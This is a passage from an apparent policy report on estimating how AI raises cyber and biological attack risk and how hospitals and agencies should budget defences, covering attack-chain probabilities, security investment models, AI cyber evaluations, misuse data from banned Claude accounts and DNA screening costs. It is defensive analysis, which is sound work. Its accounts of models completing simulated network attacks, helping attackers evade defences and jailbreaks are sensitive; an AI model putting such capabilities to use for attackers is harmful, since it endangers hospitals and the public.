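Quantities are harder to estimate than probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while an estimate of the number of attackers can be wrong by any amount. There is little data to correct such an estimate, because criminals don't publish their failed attempts and many victims keep quiet. The nine human experts disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some were much better than others at recognising when they might be wrong, judged by whether they gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the original number.

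Both models also have to account for factors that rise together. If attacks become easier, more people may attempt them, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success. Righetti adjusts for this by hand, and the effect can be large. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their radicalisation rate rises to one per million, but they exceed 100,000 if both rise.

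Once a model can solve every task in a benchmark, a better model gets the same score and therefore the same estimated risk, even if it can break into networks that the first one can't. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks that models were then far from completing, but models' cyber capabilities have improved quickly since October 2025. Given the results that AISI published during 2026, the estimates for an AI system that solves every task are probably a better guide to today's risk than the ones labelled "state of the art".

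Both benchmarks also omit social engineering, the manipulation of people, even though phishing is the scenario with the largest increase. According to the simulated experts, AI would help by writing personalised emails and researching victims. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's evidence that phishing didn't noticeably increase in 2023 is a reason for caution, although it concerns much weaker models.

Rare disasters are hard to capture in both models. SaferAI's experts gave ranges for the average damage, and these ranges can leave out the occasional attack that is hundreds of times worse than usual. Murray and colleagues think this probably makes their totals too low and recommend modelling such attacks separately. Righetti found that most sources put the average epidemic at between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the average falls to between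 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

Both models also assume that defenders don't respond. Righetti's figures include no new safeguards, and in SaferAI's, attackers have full access to the AI and face the same defences as before.

### Using numbers that may be wrong

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but they published them because specific figures let experts see exactly where they disagree, which is hard when everyone has only called the risk "significant". In the review of Righetti's model, for example, the six subject experts' median estimate of how many people could make a virus with AI's help was 350,000, compared with Righetti's 981,000. This difference suggests laboratory and operational success as subjects for further research.

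Murray and colleagues think their results can already help with relative judgements, such as which risks to address first. That is reasonable for large differences within a scenario. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable, because the simulated experts narrowed the ranges more in some scenarios than in others.

Researchers can at least compare cyber estimates with real losses. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and consistent statistics show no change, Murray and colleagues would treat that as strong evidence against the model. Nobody can check Righetti's model this way, because even with a 1% yearly risk, decades would usually pass without an epidemic.

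Both models estimate worldwide harm, so a hospital has to calculate its own expected loss by applying the models' estimated changes in the number of attacks and their success rate to its own records. The estimates may not need to be precise. The hypothetical hospital with 20 ransomware attempts a year should add better backups once the chance of each attempt succeeding triples, from 1% to 3%. If all the plausible estimates are below that, it should buy only patching. If they fall on both sides, as when human experts expect a fivefold increase and simulated experts expect a 50% increase, the hospital needs a better estimate before it can choose.

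## Which stage of an attack should a defender strengthen?

An estimate of total harm may convince a hospital that it needs better defences, but the hospital still has to choose between catching fake emails, patching software and stopping intruders from spreading through its network. To help with this choice, Rodriguez and colleagues designed a framework that looks for the stages of an attack that AI makes much cheaper, so that defenders can concentrate on them. The arithmetic of attack chains supports this approach only in some cases.

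### A method based on attackers' costs

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cyber is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to take a lot of money, time or skill. Finding a zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, can take experts months. The researchers compare their method to the way economists measure inflation, by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods. It has four steps:

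1. Fill the basket with representative attacks. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents. They chose seven types of attack that are common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a website with traffic), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting communications), SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form), cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in web pages) and zero-day attacks.
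2. Find the bottlenecks in each type of attack.
3. Test AI models on tasks from those bottlenecks, measuring how quickly and reliably they work, how much skill the user needs and how easily the work extends to more targets.
4. Combine the results into a score for how far a model lowers the attacker's costs.

For the second step, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the resources needed to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax data breach. They assumed a typical Google security expert would do the work without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues count a stage as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

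| Stage | Average share of the attack's cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

The experts were estimating attackers' costs for some of the most damaging attacks in recent history, several of them carried out by states. A criminal who rents ransomware to attack a small clinic will have quite different costs.

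### What the first results suggested

Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges and allowed it 30 commands for each. It solved 11, but only one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded on 40% of the challenges in operational security (staying hidden), 30% in malware development, 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in exploitation. They suggest that it did best at staying hidden because those tasks relied less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands.

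They judged that the model could not give attackers any breakthrough capability. But they saw a gap in defences against evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in), mainly at the installation and command-and-control stages, where intruders disable security software and disguise their traffic. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), a summary for defenders, added that existing AI tests often overlooked both skills.

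The evidence for this ranking was weak. The four percentages fit scores of 6 out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16, which add up to the reported 11 out of 50. If those were the scores, solving one more reconnaissance challenge would have doubled that skill's score.

The priorities also don't match the cost survey well. Installation and command and control together account for less than 10% of an average attack's cost, so an AI system that did both for free would save no more than that. Cutting the cost of weaponization by 30% would save slightly more. The paper reports success rates and a colour-coded chart of likely cost reductions, but it doesn't give the savings in dollars or working days needed to determine which stage matters most.

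### What newer models did to the ranking

Google later tested Gemini 3 Pro on the same challenges. It solved 11 of the 12 hardest, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It had at least ten attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. When a model solves nearly every challenge, its scores for the different skills are all close to 100%, so they can no longer be used to rank the stages. However, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 new challenges that simulated complete attacks, so it had most of the separate skills but could not yet combine them.

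Exploitation, the weakest skill in the first test, has since become a strength. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the security firm XBOW tested Claude Mythos Preview and rated it good to excellent at finding vulnerabilities, but only fair or mediocre at some tasks that required judgement, such as threat modelling. A defender who had followed the 2025 scores literally would have given exploitation the lowest priority about a year before AI became very good at it.

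Models have also improved at combining the stages. In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange* reported that six leading AI systems could find flaws, exploit them and extend a break-in, but could not yet reliably carry out complete attacks. By December, two OpenAI models were getting through AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

Evidence from real attackers looks more like the 2025 ranking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 84% had used Claude to help evade defences and 67% to develop malware, but only 6.5% to spread from one machine to others inside a network (lateral movement). In the second half of that period, use shifted somewhat from building malware towards exploring networks and extracting data.

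These figures show what attackers asked for, which may differ from what helped them most. They also come from a single company, which selected accounts with enough detail to classify. The most dangerous attacker in the data, a group running an espionage campaign, used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk attackers did. It stood out because its software let Claude carry out one stage after another without waiting for a person, an ability that a ranking of separate stages leaves out.

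### When every stage has to succeed

Even with an accurate and current ranking, a defender should not automatically spend where uplift is largest. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out the standard rule for an attack in which every stage is necessary. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of getting through that stage, given that the attacker got through all the earlier ones.

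Suppose an attack has four stages, which succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, so the whole attack succeeds with a probability of 0.054. AI then raises the second probability to 0.6, which triples the total to 0.162. Halving any one of the four probabilities would now halve the total, to 0.081. If a hospital can halve the fourth for $50,000 and the second for $100,000, it should start with the fourth, even though AI gave attackers no help there.

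The uplift makes every one of these controls more valuable, which is a reason to spend more on defending the whole chain. Before AI, halving the attacker's chance of success at any one stage would have prevented 27 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, and now it prevents 81.

This result assumes that the controls work as well against attackers with AI as they did before, but some won't. For instance, making software harder to reverse-engineer mostly slows attackers down, so it may achieve little once an AI system does the tedious work. The hospital should therefore check whether its existing controls still work at the stage where AI helps attackers most.

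Unlike defenders, AI developers can use safeguards to remove the uplift itself. If a developer could stop its model from helping with the second stage, and attackers had no equally good substitute, the chance of success at that stage would return to 0.2 and the chance for the whole attack to 0.054. Developers can do little about the other three stages, so it makes sense for them to concentrate on the largest uplift. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly recommends testing whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at bottleneck tasks such as finding zero-days, writing complex malware and moving through a network. It notes that bottlenecks can occur at any stage.

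The value of strengthening a stage depends on how many times an attacker can attempt it. An attacker with a 0.5 chance of passing a stage will almost certainly get through in ten independent attempts. If the defender halves the chance per attempt to 0.25, the attacker still gets through 94% of the time. Because AI agents can repeat attempts with little effort, a control that locks the attacker out after one or two failures may be worth far more than one that makes each attempt harder.

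### Why multiplied stages can give the wrong total

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack can give an estimate that is far off. Anterola and colleagues do this for eight stages of a criminal group's takeover of a company network and get 0.084. Their figures, adapted from SaferAI's model of ransomware against small firms, range from 0.5 for running malicious code to 1 for reconnaissance. In AISI's 32-step simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, a rate of 0.60. Anterola and colleagues treat both numbers as estimates of the same probability and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

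Part of the gap probably comes from the test conditions. AISI's simulation started inside the network, and leaving out the step of getting in raises the product to 0.14. The simulation also had no active defenders, and its goal was to take over the network, whereas SaferAI's model assumes a ransomware attack.

Correlation between stages can also make the product of their chances too low an estimate of an attack's success. Suppose half of all firms are careless and half are careful. An attacker has a 0.9 chance of passing each of two stages at a careless firm, and a 0.1 chance at a careful one. The average chance is 0.5 at each stage, which suggests that 25% of attacks succeed. The actual figure is 41%, because an attacker who gets through the first stage is probably inside a careless firm. The product is exact if the second chance describes only attackers who passed the first stage, but people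 often estimate each stage separately.

An estimate that is seven times too low doesn't change which stage is cheapest to halve, but it makes every control look a seventh as valuable as it is, so a defender could easily decide to buy none.

### When there is more than one way in

Attackers often have a choice of routes, especially for getting into a network. If an attacker tries both phishing and exploiting a software flaw, and the attempts are independent, then Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one works as:

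P = 1 − (1 − p of phishing) × (1 − p of exploitation)

Suppose phishing succeeds with probability 0.3 and exploitation with probability 0.05, and the hospital can buy a control that cuts either probability by 80%. AI then raises the probability that exploitation succeeds to 0.3. The table shows the attacker's chance of getting in.

| Control | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.335 | 0.510 |
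| On phishing | 0.107 | 0.342 |
| On exploitation | 0.307 | 0.342 |
| On both | 0.069 | 0.116 |

Before AI, the phishing control reduces the chance by 0.228 and the exploitation control, faster patching, by only 0.028. If they cost the same, the hospital should clearly start with the phishing control. With the AI uplift, each reduces the chance by 0.168, so they now rank equally. Faster patching has become six times as valuable, while the phishing control has lost about a quarter of its value because more of the attackers whose phishing it blocks get in through a software flaw instead. An attacker who sees the phishing control and deliberately switches route would reduce its value further.

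After AI, buying both controls cuts the chance by 0.394, more than twice what either achieves alone. A hospital with several open routes may therefore get disappointing results from its first purchase and better ones from its second. When every stage is necessary, the second control adds less than the first. In the four-stage example, halving the attacker's chance of success at one stage cuts the overall chance by 0.081, and doing the same at a second stage cuts it by only another 0.041.

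Most real attacks combine the two structures: an attacker can get in by any of several routes but must then pass through the same stages. Suppose that, after getting in, the attacker has a 0.4 chance of spreading to the machines that matter. With AI, the overall chance is 0.510 × 0.4, or 0.204. The phishing control would reduce it to 0.137, but a control that halves the chance of spreading would reduce it to 0.102. The control on spreading works against every intruder, including those who got in by a route the hospital hadn't thought of.

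This gives a better reason for the 2025 advice to focus on intruders who are already inside. Detecting them is useful whichever entry route AI improves next, even if AI barely helps them stay hidden.

### Costs and probabilities

Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks in the attacker's costs. Murray and colleagues put more weight on the probability of success at each stage, and suggest that this measure may apply more universally across kinds of risk. The two measures can give different results. For example, writing malware may be expensive but almost certain to work eventually, while a phishing email is cheap to send but usually fails.

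Costs affect how many attacks people can afford to launch, and probabilities determine how many of those succeed. Costs add up across the stages instead of multiplying, so a percentage cut matters more at a stage that makes up more of the total. On the survey's averages, halving the cost of weaponization makes an attack 18% cheaper, so an attacker with a fixed budget could launch 22% more attacks. Making installation free would allow only 3% more.

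However, averages per attack can be misleading when attackers reuse their work. A criminal can use the same malware against thousands of victims, so writing it may take very little effort per victim, but researching a hospital's staff takes new effort for each hospital. For attacks on many victims, AI that automates this research could therefore matter more than AI that writes malware, even though weaponization has the larger share in the survey.

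Cost is also a poor guide to which stages a hospital can affect. Weaponization happens mostly on the attacker's computers, where the hospital's controls don't reach. AI developers can do more about it by making their models refuse to write malicious code and by banning users who ask for it. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has extended its detection systems to cover the techniques most associated with high-risk attackers.

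### The data a defender needs

A hospital comparing controls needs to know which routes attackers can take, how likely they are to pass each stage once they have passed the earlier ones, and how much each control changes those chances. Public AI tests provide little of this information. AISI's simulations start inside the network, so they can't show whether AI helps attackers more with phishing or with exploitation, even though AI's help with getting in is the most likely to change which control is best.

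Total scores can also obscure where a model failed. In April's "Cooling Tower" test, AISI noted that Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the result didn't show how well it could attack industrial machinery. Testers could measure that by starting some runs partway through the attack. They could also publish the share of runs that pass each stage alongside the average number of steps.

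The hospital's own records can fill some of the gaps. Suppose they show that 50 intruders obtained a working password, 20 of them ran malicious code, and 4 of those 20 reached a second machine. The estimated chance of getting from a password to running code is 40%, and the estimated chance of then reaching a second machine is 20%. But the second estimate is based on only 20 intruders, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. The records also leave out intruders whom nobody noticed, and the attackers they cover used older AI models.

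Mock attacks can provide newer evidence. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that red teams imitate attackers who use AI, based on the techniques seen in real incidents and the stages where tests show AI reducing the resources attackers need. If the red team runs the same attack with and without a proposed control, the hospital can estimate how much that control reduces the attack's chance of success on its own network. The hospital should let the team retry after failures, as a real attacker with an AI agent would.

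## How much should be spent, and on which defences?

Once a hospital has estimated how much each defence reduces an attack's chance of success, it can work out how much expected loss each extra dollar removes. Under decision analysis, which compares actions by their expected results, the hospital should move money towards the defence that removes the most loss per extra dollar, until the last dollar spent on each defence removes the same amount. It should stop adding money when the next dollar would remove less than a dollar of expected loss.

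Suppose patching protects the hospital against ransomware and payment checks protect it against fraud. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each additional $100,000 of annual spending reduces the expected loss.

| | Patching | Payment checks |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Second $100,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Third $100,000 | $80,000 | $90,000 |

The hospital should spend $200,000 on each defence, because a third $100,000 on either would cost more than it saves. If AI then doubles the ransomware risk, every figure in the patching column doubles. The third $100,000 of patching would then save $160,000, so the hospital should buy it and raise its budget to $500,000. If the budget can't go above $400,000, the hospital should cut the second $100,000 of payment checks to pay for the extra patching. With a budget of $300,000, it should keep the same split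 as before, $200,000 for patching and $100,000 for payment checks.

Choosing purchases one at a time works only if each adds less protection than the one before. When that isn't true, as with controls on alternative routes into a network, the hospital has to compare whole combinations of purchases.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

In 2002 Gordon and Loeb applied this rule to security budgets, in a model that researchers still use and extend. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, restate it with three fixed quantities: the probability p that an attack occurs, the probability v that it succeeds against existing defences, and the loss ℓ if it does. Spending a further z dollars lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v). The expected net benefit is then:

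(v − S(z, v)) × pℓ − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the previous dollar did. They also assume that the defender decides once and cares only about the average result, so a small chance of bankruptcy gets no extra weight. The net benefit is greatest at the spending level z* where:

−S_z(z*, v) × pℓ = 1

Here S_z is the change in breach probability per extra dollar. Under the equation, spending stops when the last dollar removes exactly one dollar of expected loss.

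To get a budget from this, the defender needs a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb's first is v/(αz+1)^β, where α and β describe how well spending works. Suppose β is 1 and α is 0.00001 per dollar, so that the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach. If an attack is certain and a breach would cost $10 million, the best budget is:

z* = (√(α × v × $10 million) − 1) / α

With a breach probability of 0.2, the best budget is about $347,000. If AI uplift doubles the probability to 0.4, the best budget grows by only 53%, to about $532,000. Even after spending the larger sum, the hospital has a 6.3% chance of a breach instead of 4.5%.

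Gordon and Loeb showed that under both of their formulas, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) reports that later work extended this result to all "log-convex" formulas, in which each extra dollar cuts the remaining breach probability by the same percentage as the dollar before it, or a smaller one.

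The 37% figure is an upper limit on new spending and a poor target. In the example, the best budget is 17% of the expected loss before the uplift and 13% after it. A hospital that spent 37% after the uplift would spend almost three times the best budget.

An AI evaluation can help a defender estimate the breach probability, v, but the budget also depends on how effective each dollar of defence is, α, which has to be estimated from other evidence, such as mock attacks. If AI doubles v and halves α, the best budget doubles to $694,000.

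### When a weak system deserves less

Gordon and Loeb's second formula is v^(αz+1). With the same α and the same loss, doubling the breach probability from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the best budget from about $216,000 to $393,000, an increase of 82%. For very vulnerable systems, the results are stranger:

| Breach probability before new spending | Best budget |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | $2.1 million |
| 0.97 | $3.6 million |
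| 0.98 | $3.4 million |
| 0.99 | $0 |

If the breach probability is 0.4, the first $100,000 lowers it to 0.16 and reduces the expected loss by $2.4 million. If it is 0.99, the first $100,000 lowers it only to 0.98 and reduces the expected loss by $99,000, and later spending saves even less. So if AI uplift raises an old server's breach probability from 0.97 to 0.99, this formula implies that the hospital should stop paying to strengthen it. The expected loss is still $9.9 million, so the hospital should probably replace the server, disconnect it or limit the damage with backups.

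The first formula would give the same server a budget of $895,000. A hospital therefore needs evidence of how spending affects its weakest systems before relying on either figure.

### Attackers who keep trying

Ebel and Mitra object that Gordon and Loeb leave out the attacker's choices, and find that the best defence budget is generally much higher when those choices are included. In their model, the attacker makes as many attempts as are profitable. The defender can reduce the chance that each attempt succeeds, or spend enough to make even one attempt unprofitable.

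In one of their examples, each attempt costs the attacker 1 unit of money and starts with a 0.75 chance of success. A breach gains the attacker 10 units and costs the defender 10. Gordon and Loeb's first formula, applied to a single attack, gives a budget of 1.7 units. With that budget, against an attacker who can try repeatedly, the defender's spending and expected loss total 8.6. Spending 6.9 is better, even though it is far above the 37% ceiling, because it makes attacking unprofitable and removes the loss.

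A greater threat doesn't always justify spending more, though. If AI makes each attempt 30% cheaper in this example, deterring the attacker would cost 10.1 units, more than the breach, so the defender should spend almost nothing on this defence. Ebel and Mitra's model also assumes that attackers calculate carefully and that the defender knows how they decide, which a hospital rarely does.

Callegaro and colleagues model attacks that come in bursts, as often happens after someone discovers a software flaw, and defences that lose value as technology changes. In their simulations, a defender who adjusts spending as attacks arrive does significantly better than one with a fixed budget. This gives the hospital another reason to hold back part of its yearly budget.

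### What biological safeguards are worth

A public agency can apply the same rule to epidemics, but it has to rely on forecasts. The survey that informed Righetti's estimates is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which Williams, Righetti and colleagues published in July 2025. They asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median answers were:

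- 0.3% as things stood
- 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus
- 0.4% in that same scenario, if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's refusals) and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders

The model safeguards in the survey also included a ban on releasing the most advanced models as open-weight.

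Together, the two safeguards reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, this means 850 fewer expected deaths a year. At the $8.75 million per death that Righetti uses, preventing them is worth about $7.4 billion a year, so the world should be willing to pay up to that amount for the pair.

That value could be much too low, because 100,000 deaths was the survey's minimum. With Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the same reduction would be worth about $186 billion a year. The original value could also be too high, because it assumes that AI helps novices far more than it did in the Active Site trial. If the safeguards removed the same share, about two-thirds, of the original 0.3% risk, they would be worth $1.8 billion at 100,000 deaths. Even that is probably too high, because some of the original risk has nothing to do with AI.

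The survey also shows how hard it is to predict when a capability will arrive. The experts' median estimate of the risk rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which most participants expected to happen only after 2030. Williams and colleagues ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025. The experts wouldn't necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now, because they may have assumed that an AI system able to pass the test so early would also have other dangerous abilities.

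Forecasters respond to trial results, but not in proportion to them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the 2028 risk after seeing the Active Site results. They predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. By their estimates, an agency that raised its spending fivefold after such a trial would be overreacting.

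### Dividing the credit between two safeguards

The 0.4% forecast assumes both safeguards are in place. An agency deciding whether to require DNA screening needs to know how much the screening would add to whatever AI companies are already doing.

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) estimates that mandatory screening in the EU would stop 35% of attacks. If that share held worldwide, and screening and model safeguards worked independently, model safeguards would have to remove about 51% of the risk to explain the experts' combined figure. Under these assumptions, screening would reduce the yearly risk by 0.44 percentage points if it were the only safeguard, but by 0.22 points if model safeguards were already in place. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, those reductions are worth $3.8 billion and $1.9 billion a year.

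As open-weight models become more capable, the value of DNA screening should move back towards the higher figure. Screening still works when the attacker's AI system has no restrictions, as long as the attacker has to order the DNA from a company that screens.

### What DNA screening costs

RAND compared three ways of increasing screening in the EU: voluntary guidance, a condition attached to EU research funding, and a legal requirement like the one in the European Commission's proposed Biotech Act. The table shows RAND's average yearly estimates over ten years and the benefit of each extra euro compared with the row above.

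| Policy | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per extra euro | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €38 million | €180 million | €4.70 | 1% |
| Funding condition | €140 million | €920 million | €7.30 | 6% |
| Legal requirement | €660 million | €4.1 billion | €6.10 | 35% |

A legal requirement is a better choice than the funding condition, even though the funding condition has the highest overall ratio of benefit to cost. Moving from the funding condition to a legal requirement returns about €6 for each extra euro and adds about €2.7 billion a year in net benefit. RAND's summary gives the average net benefit of a legal requirement as €4.6 billion a year, but its detailed results show that €4.6 billion is the figure for 2036 and the average is €3.5 billion.

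Public administration and enforcement make up less than €20 million of the yearly cost of a legal screening requirement. The largest item, €310 million, comes from legitimate research that screening delays, prevents or drives abroad. Screening by DNA companies costs another €270 million. RAND expects screening to flag between 0.5% and 4% of orders, and staff to release at least 95% of those after a check costing about €100. The €100 estimate may be too high, as some companies report paying $20 to check a customer. Screening would add about 20% to the cost of ordering DNA, but DNA is usually less than 1% of a research budget.

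Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, likewise report that screening software is cheap or free and that the expensive part is skilled staff reviewing doubtful orders. Nearly all the companies and scientists they interviewed said the biggest cost was uncertainty about what counts as good enough screening. If so, a clear legal standard could reduce costs as well as increase coverage. Hovde and colleagues support mandatory screening, and cite a UK analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that found £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent. RAND adapted its model from the same analysis, so the two studies are not independent evidence that the benefits of screening exceed its costs.

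The benefits are much less certain than the costs. RAND's 90% range for the average benefit of a legal requirement runs from €300 million to €14.8 billion a year, and about 7% of its simulations across the three policies ended in a net loss. RAND expects roughly 44% of the benefit to come from preventing accidents. Preventing attacks would by itself return about €3.50 for each euro spent on a legal requirement.

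A more serious problem is that RAND treats the expert survey's 1.5% forecast as the yearly chance of an event about as harmful as COVID-19, and uses it to support a 1% chance in 2027. But the experts were forecasting epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, many of which would be far smaller than COVID-19. RAND assumes that a large epidemic would cost the EU between €12 trillion and €28 trillion.

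RAND calculates that a legal requirement would still break even in 2036 if the 2027 chance of a large epidemic were only 0.06%, or if the epidemics it prevented cost €1 trillion each. These limits are reassuring, but each comes from changing only one assumption. Both correspond to an expected loss of roughly €10 billion a year. A 0.3% chance of an epidemic that costs €3 trillion gives an expected loss of €9 billion, so two moderate errors together could make the policy cost slightly more than it saves.

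### Harm that falls on others

So far, the budget has been based only on the hospital's own losses. A breach can also harm patients, suppliers and other hospitals, and a private defender has little financial reason to prevent losses it won't have to pay for.

Suppose a breach costs the hospital $10 million and everyone else $30 million. With Gordon and Loeb's first formula and a breach probability of 0.4, the best budget is still $532,000 if the hospital counts only its own losses. If it counts everyone's losses, the best budget is $1.16 million. The extra $632,000 would prevent about $1.26 million of expected loss, but only $316,000 of that would be the hospital's own. A subsidy, or liability for the harm to others, could make the larger budget worthwhile for the hospital.

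A warning from an AI evaluation can raise a hospital's budget too little, even if the hospital believes the warning and calculates perfectly. The hospital will spend more to cover the extra risk to itself but ignore the extra risk to others.

The gap is far wider for companies that sell DNA, because they pay for screening while almost all the benefit of preventing an epidemic goes to other people. Customers who dislike delays can also move to a competitor that doesn't screen. NTI's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* notes that screening is becoming more expensive relative to other business costs, which increases the pressure to cut it. Many companies screen anyway, partly to protect their reputation, but Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened.

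Each company's screening also does less good while others don't screen, because an attacker who knows the market can order elsewhere. The think tank IFP estimates that about 80% of commercial providers need to screen before the risk falls meaningfully. A company that screens alone therefore pays the full cost but reduces the risk very little, which helps explain why RAND expects voluntary guidance to stop only 1% of attacks.

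Governments face a milder version of this problem, since an epidemic that starts in one country can spread to others. RAND counts only the harm that EU screening would prevent within the EU, so the worldwide benefit would be larger. It estimates that if an EU law led international suppliers to screen their other customers, the net benefit to the EU would rise by about half. A government that counts neither effect will set its screening budget too low.

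## When is another evaluation worth its cost?

A defender can spend money on defences or on finding out which defences it needs. The hypothetical hospital faces 20 ransomware attempts a year, and better backups are worth adding only if each attempt has at least a 3% chance of success. Human experts put that chance at 5%, while simulated experts put it at 1.5%. Suppose the hospital thinks each group is equally likely to be right.

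The average of the two figures is 3.25%, so without further evidence the hospital should buy the backups along with patching. That is the right choice if the true figure is 5%, but if it is 1.5%, the backups cost $900,000 a year and save only $450,000, so the hospital wastes $450,000 a year. The chance of that is one half, so the expected waste is $225,000 a year. A test that revealed the true figure would prevent the waste, so the hospital should pay up to $225,000 a year for it.

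If 1,000 hospitals face the same choice, the test is worth $225 million to them together, though no single hospital would pay more than $225,000 for it. That is a good reason for a public body such as AISI to run evaluations and publish the results.

### How to calculate the value of information

Raiffa and Schlaifer worked out much of the mathematics in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Howard argued that how much an uncertainty matters depends on what is at stake as well as on the probabilities.

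The expected value of perfect information is the gain from learning every unknown fact before choosing:

EVPI = E[max_a U(a, θ)] − max_a E[U(a, θ)]

Here a is an action, θ stands for the unknown facts, and U is the net benefit of the action given those facts. E is the average over all the values of θ the defender thinks possible, weighted by probability. In the first term, the defender learns θ before picking the best action, while in the second, the defender doesn't learn θ and picks the action with the highest average net benefit.

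A real test only gives evidence about θ. If x is the test result, the expected value of the test (usually called the expected value of sample information) is:

EVSI = E_x[max_a E[U(a, θ) | x]] − max_a E[U(a, θ)]

The vertical bar means "given". The defender sees the result, revises the probabilities and then picks the action that is best on average.

A defender may also want to know what it would be worth to settle one parameter, φ, while everything else stays uncertain. For example, φ could be the share of novices who can make a virus with AI's help. This is the expected value of partial perfect information:

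EVPPI = E_φ[max_a E[U(a, θ) | φ]] − max_a E[U(a, θ)]

None of these values can be negative, because a defender can always ignore what it learns. Neither running a test nor learning a single parameter can be worth more than having perfect information.

If the same action is best whatever the defender learns, the two terms in each formula are equal and the information has no value for that choice. It may still be valuable to a defender with different options.

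Finkel (2012), in a commentary published with *Understanding the Value of Business Information*, describes the value of perfect information as the expected regret of deciding now. In Finkel's example, a health risk kills an unknown number of people a year, 29.6 on average, and a regulator values each life at $1 million. The regulator can do nothing, require $10 million of controls that cut the risk by 80%, or require $20 million of controls that cut it by 96%. The $10 million option is best on average, but it is the best choice only about a fifth of the time. Knowing the true number of deaths would therefore be worth about $8 million a year. If the regulator were sure that the number lay between 12.5 and 62.5, the $10 million option would always be best, and knowing the exact number would be worth nothing.

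Many defenders face a simpler choice, whether or not to fund one programme with cost C and uncertain benefit B. *Value of information in risk-return analysis*, a set of slides on biosecurity decisions, gives the value of perfect information in that case:

E[max(B − C, 0)] − max(E[B] − C, 0)

The slides apply this to a $250 million programme against fire ants, with expected benefits of about $3 billion. There is a 0.07% chance that the benefits fall short of the cost, and the average shortfall in that case is about $50 million. Perfect information about the benefits is therefore worth only $35,000, so nearly any study of them would cost more than it is worth. Information is worth most when a programme's expected benefit equals its cost, because even a small change in the estimate could then change the decision.

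The value of perfect information is only an upper limit on what to pay for an evaluation. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for companies that are considering AI projects, therefore calculates the value of the specific experiment proposed. Under this framework, a company should not run an experiment that costs more than its calculated value unless someone states a separate reason for running it.

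### What forecasters learned from the laboratory trial

The Active Site trial is a rare chance to see how far one test moves informed opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The median forecaster expected 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the three core tasks. In fact, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it did. Virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 40% and 30%, while superforecasters predicted 16% and 8%.

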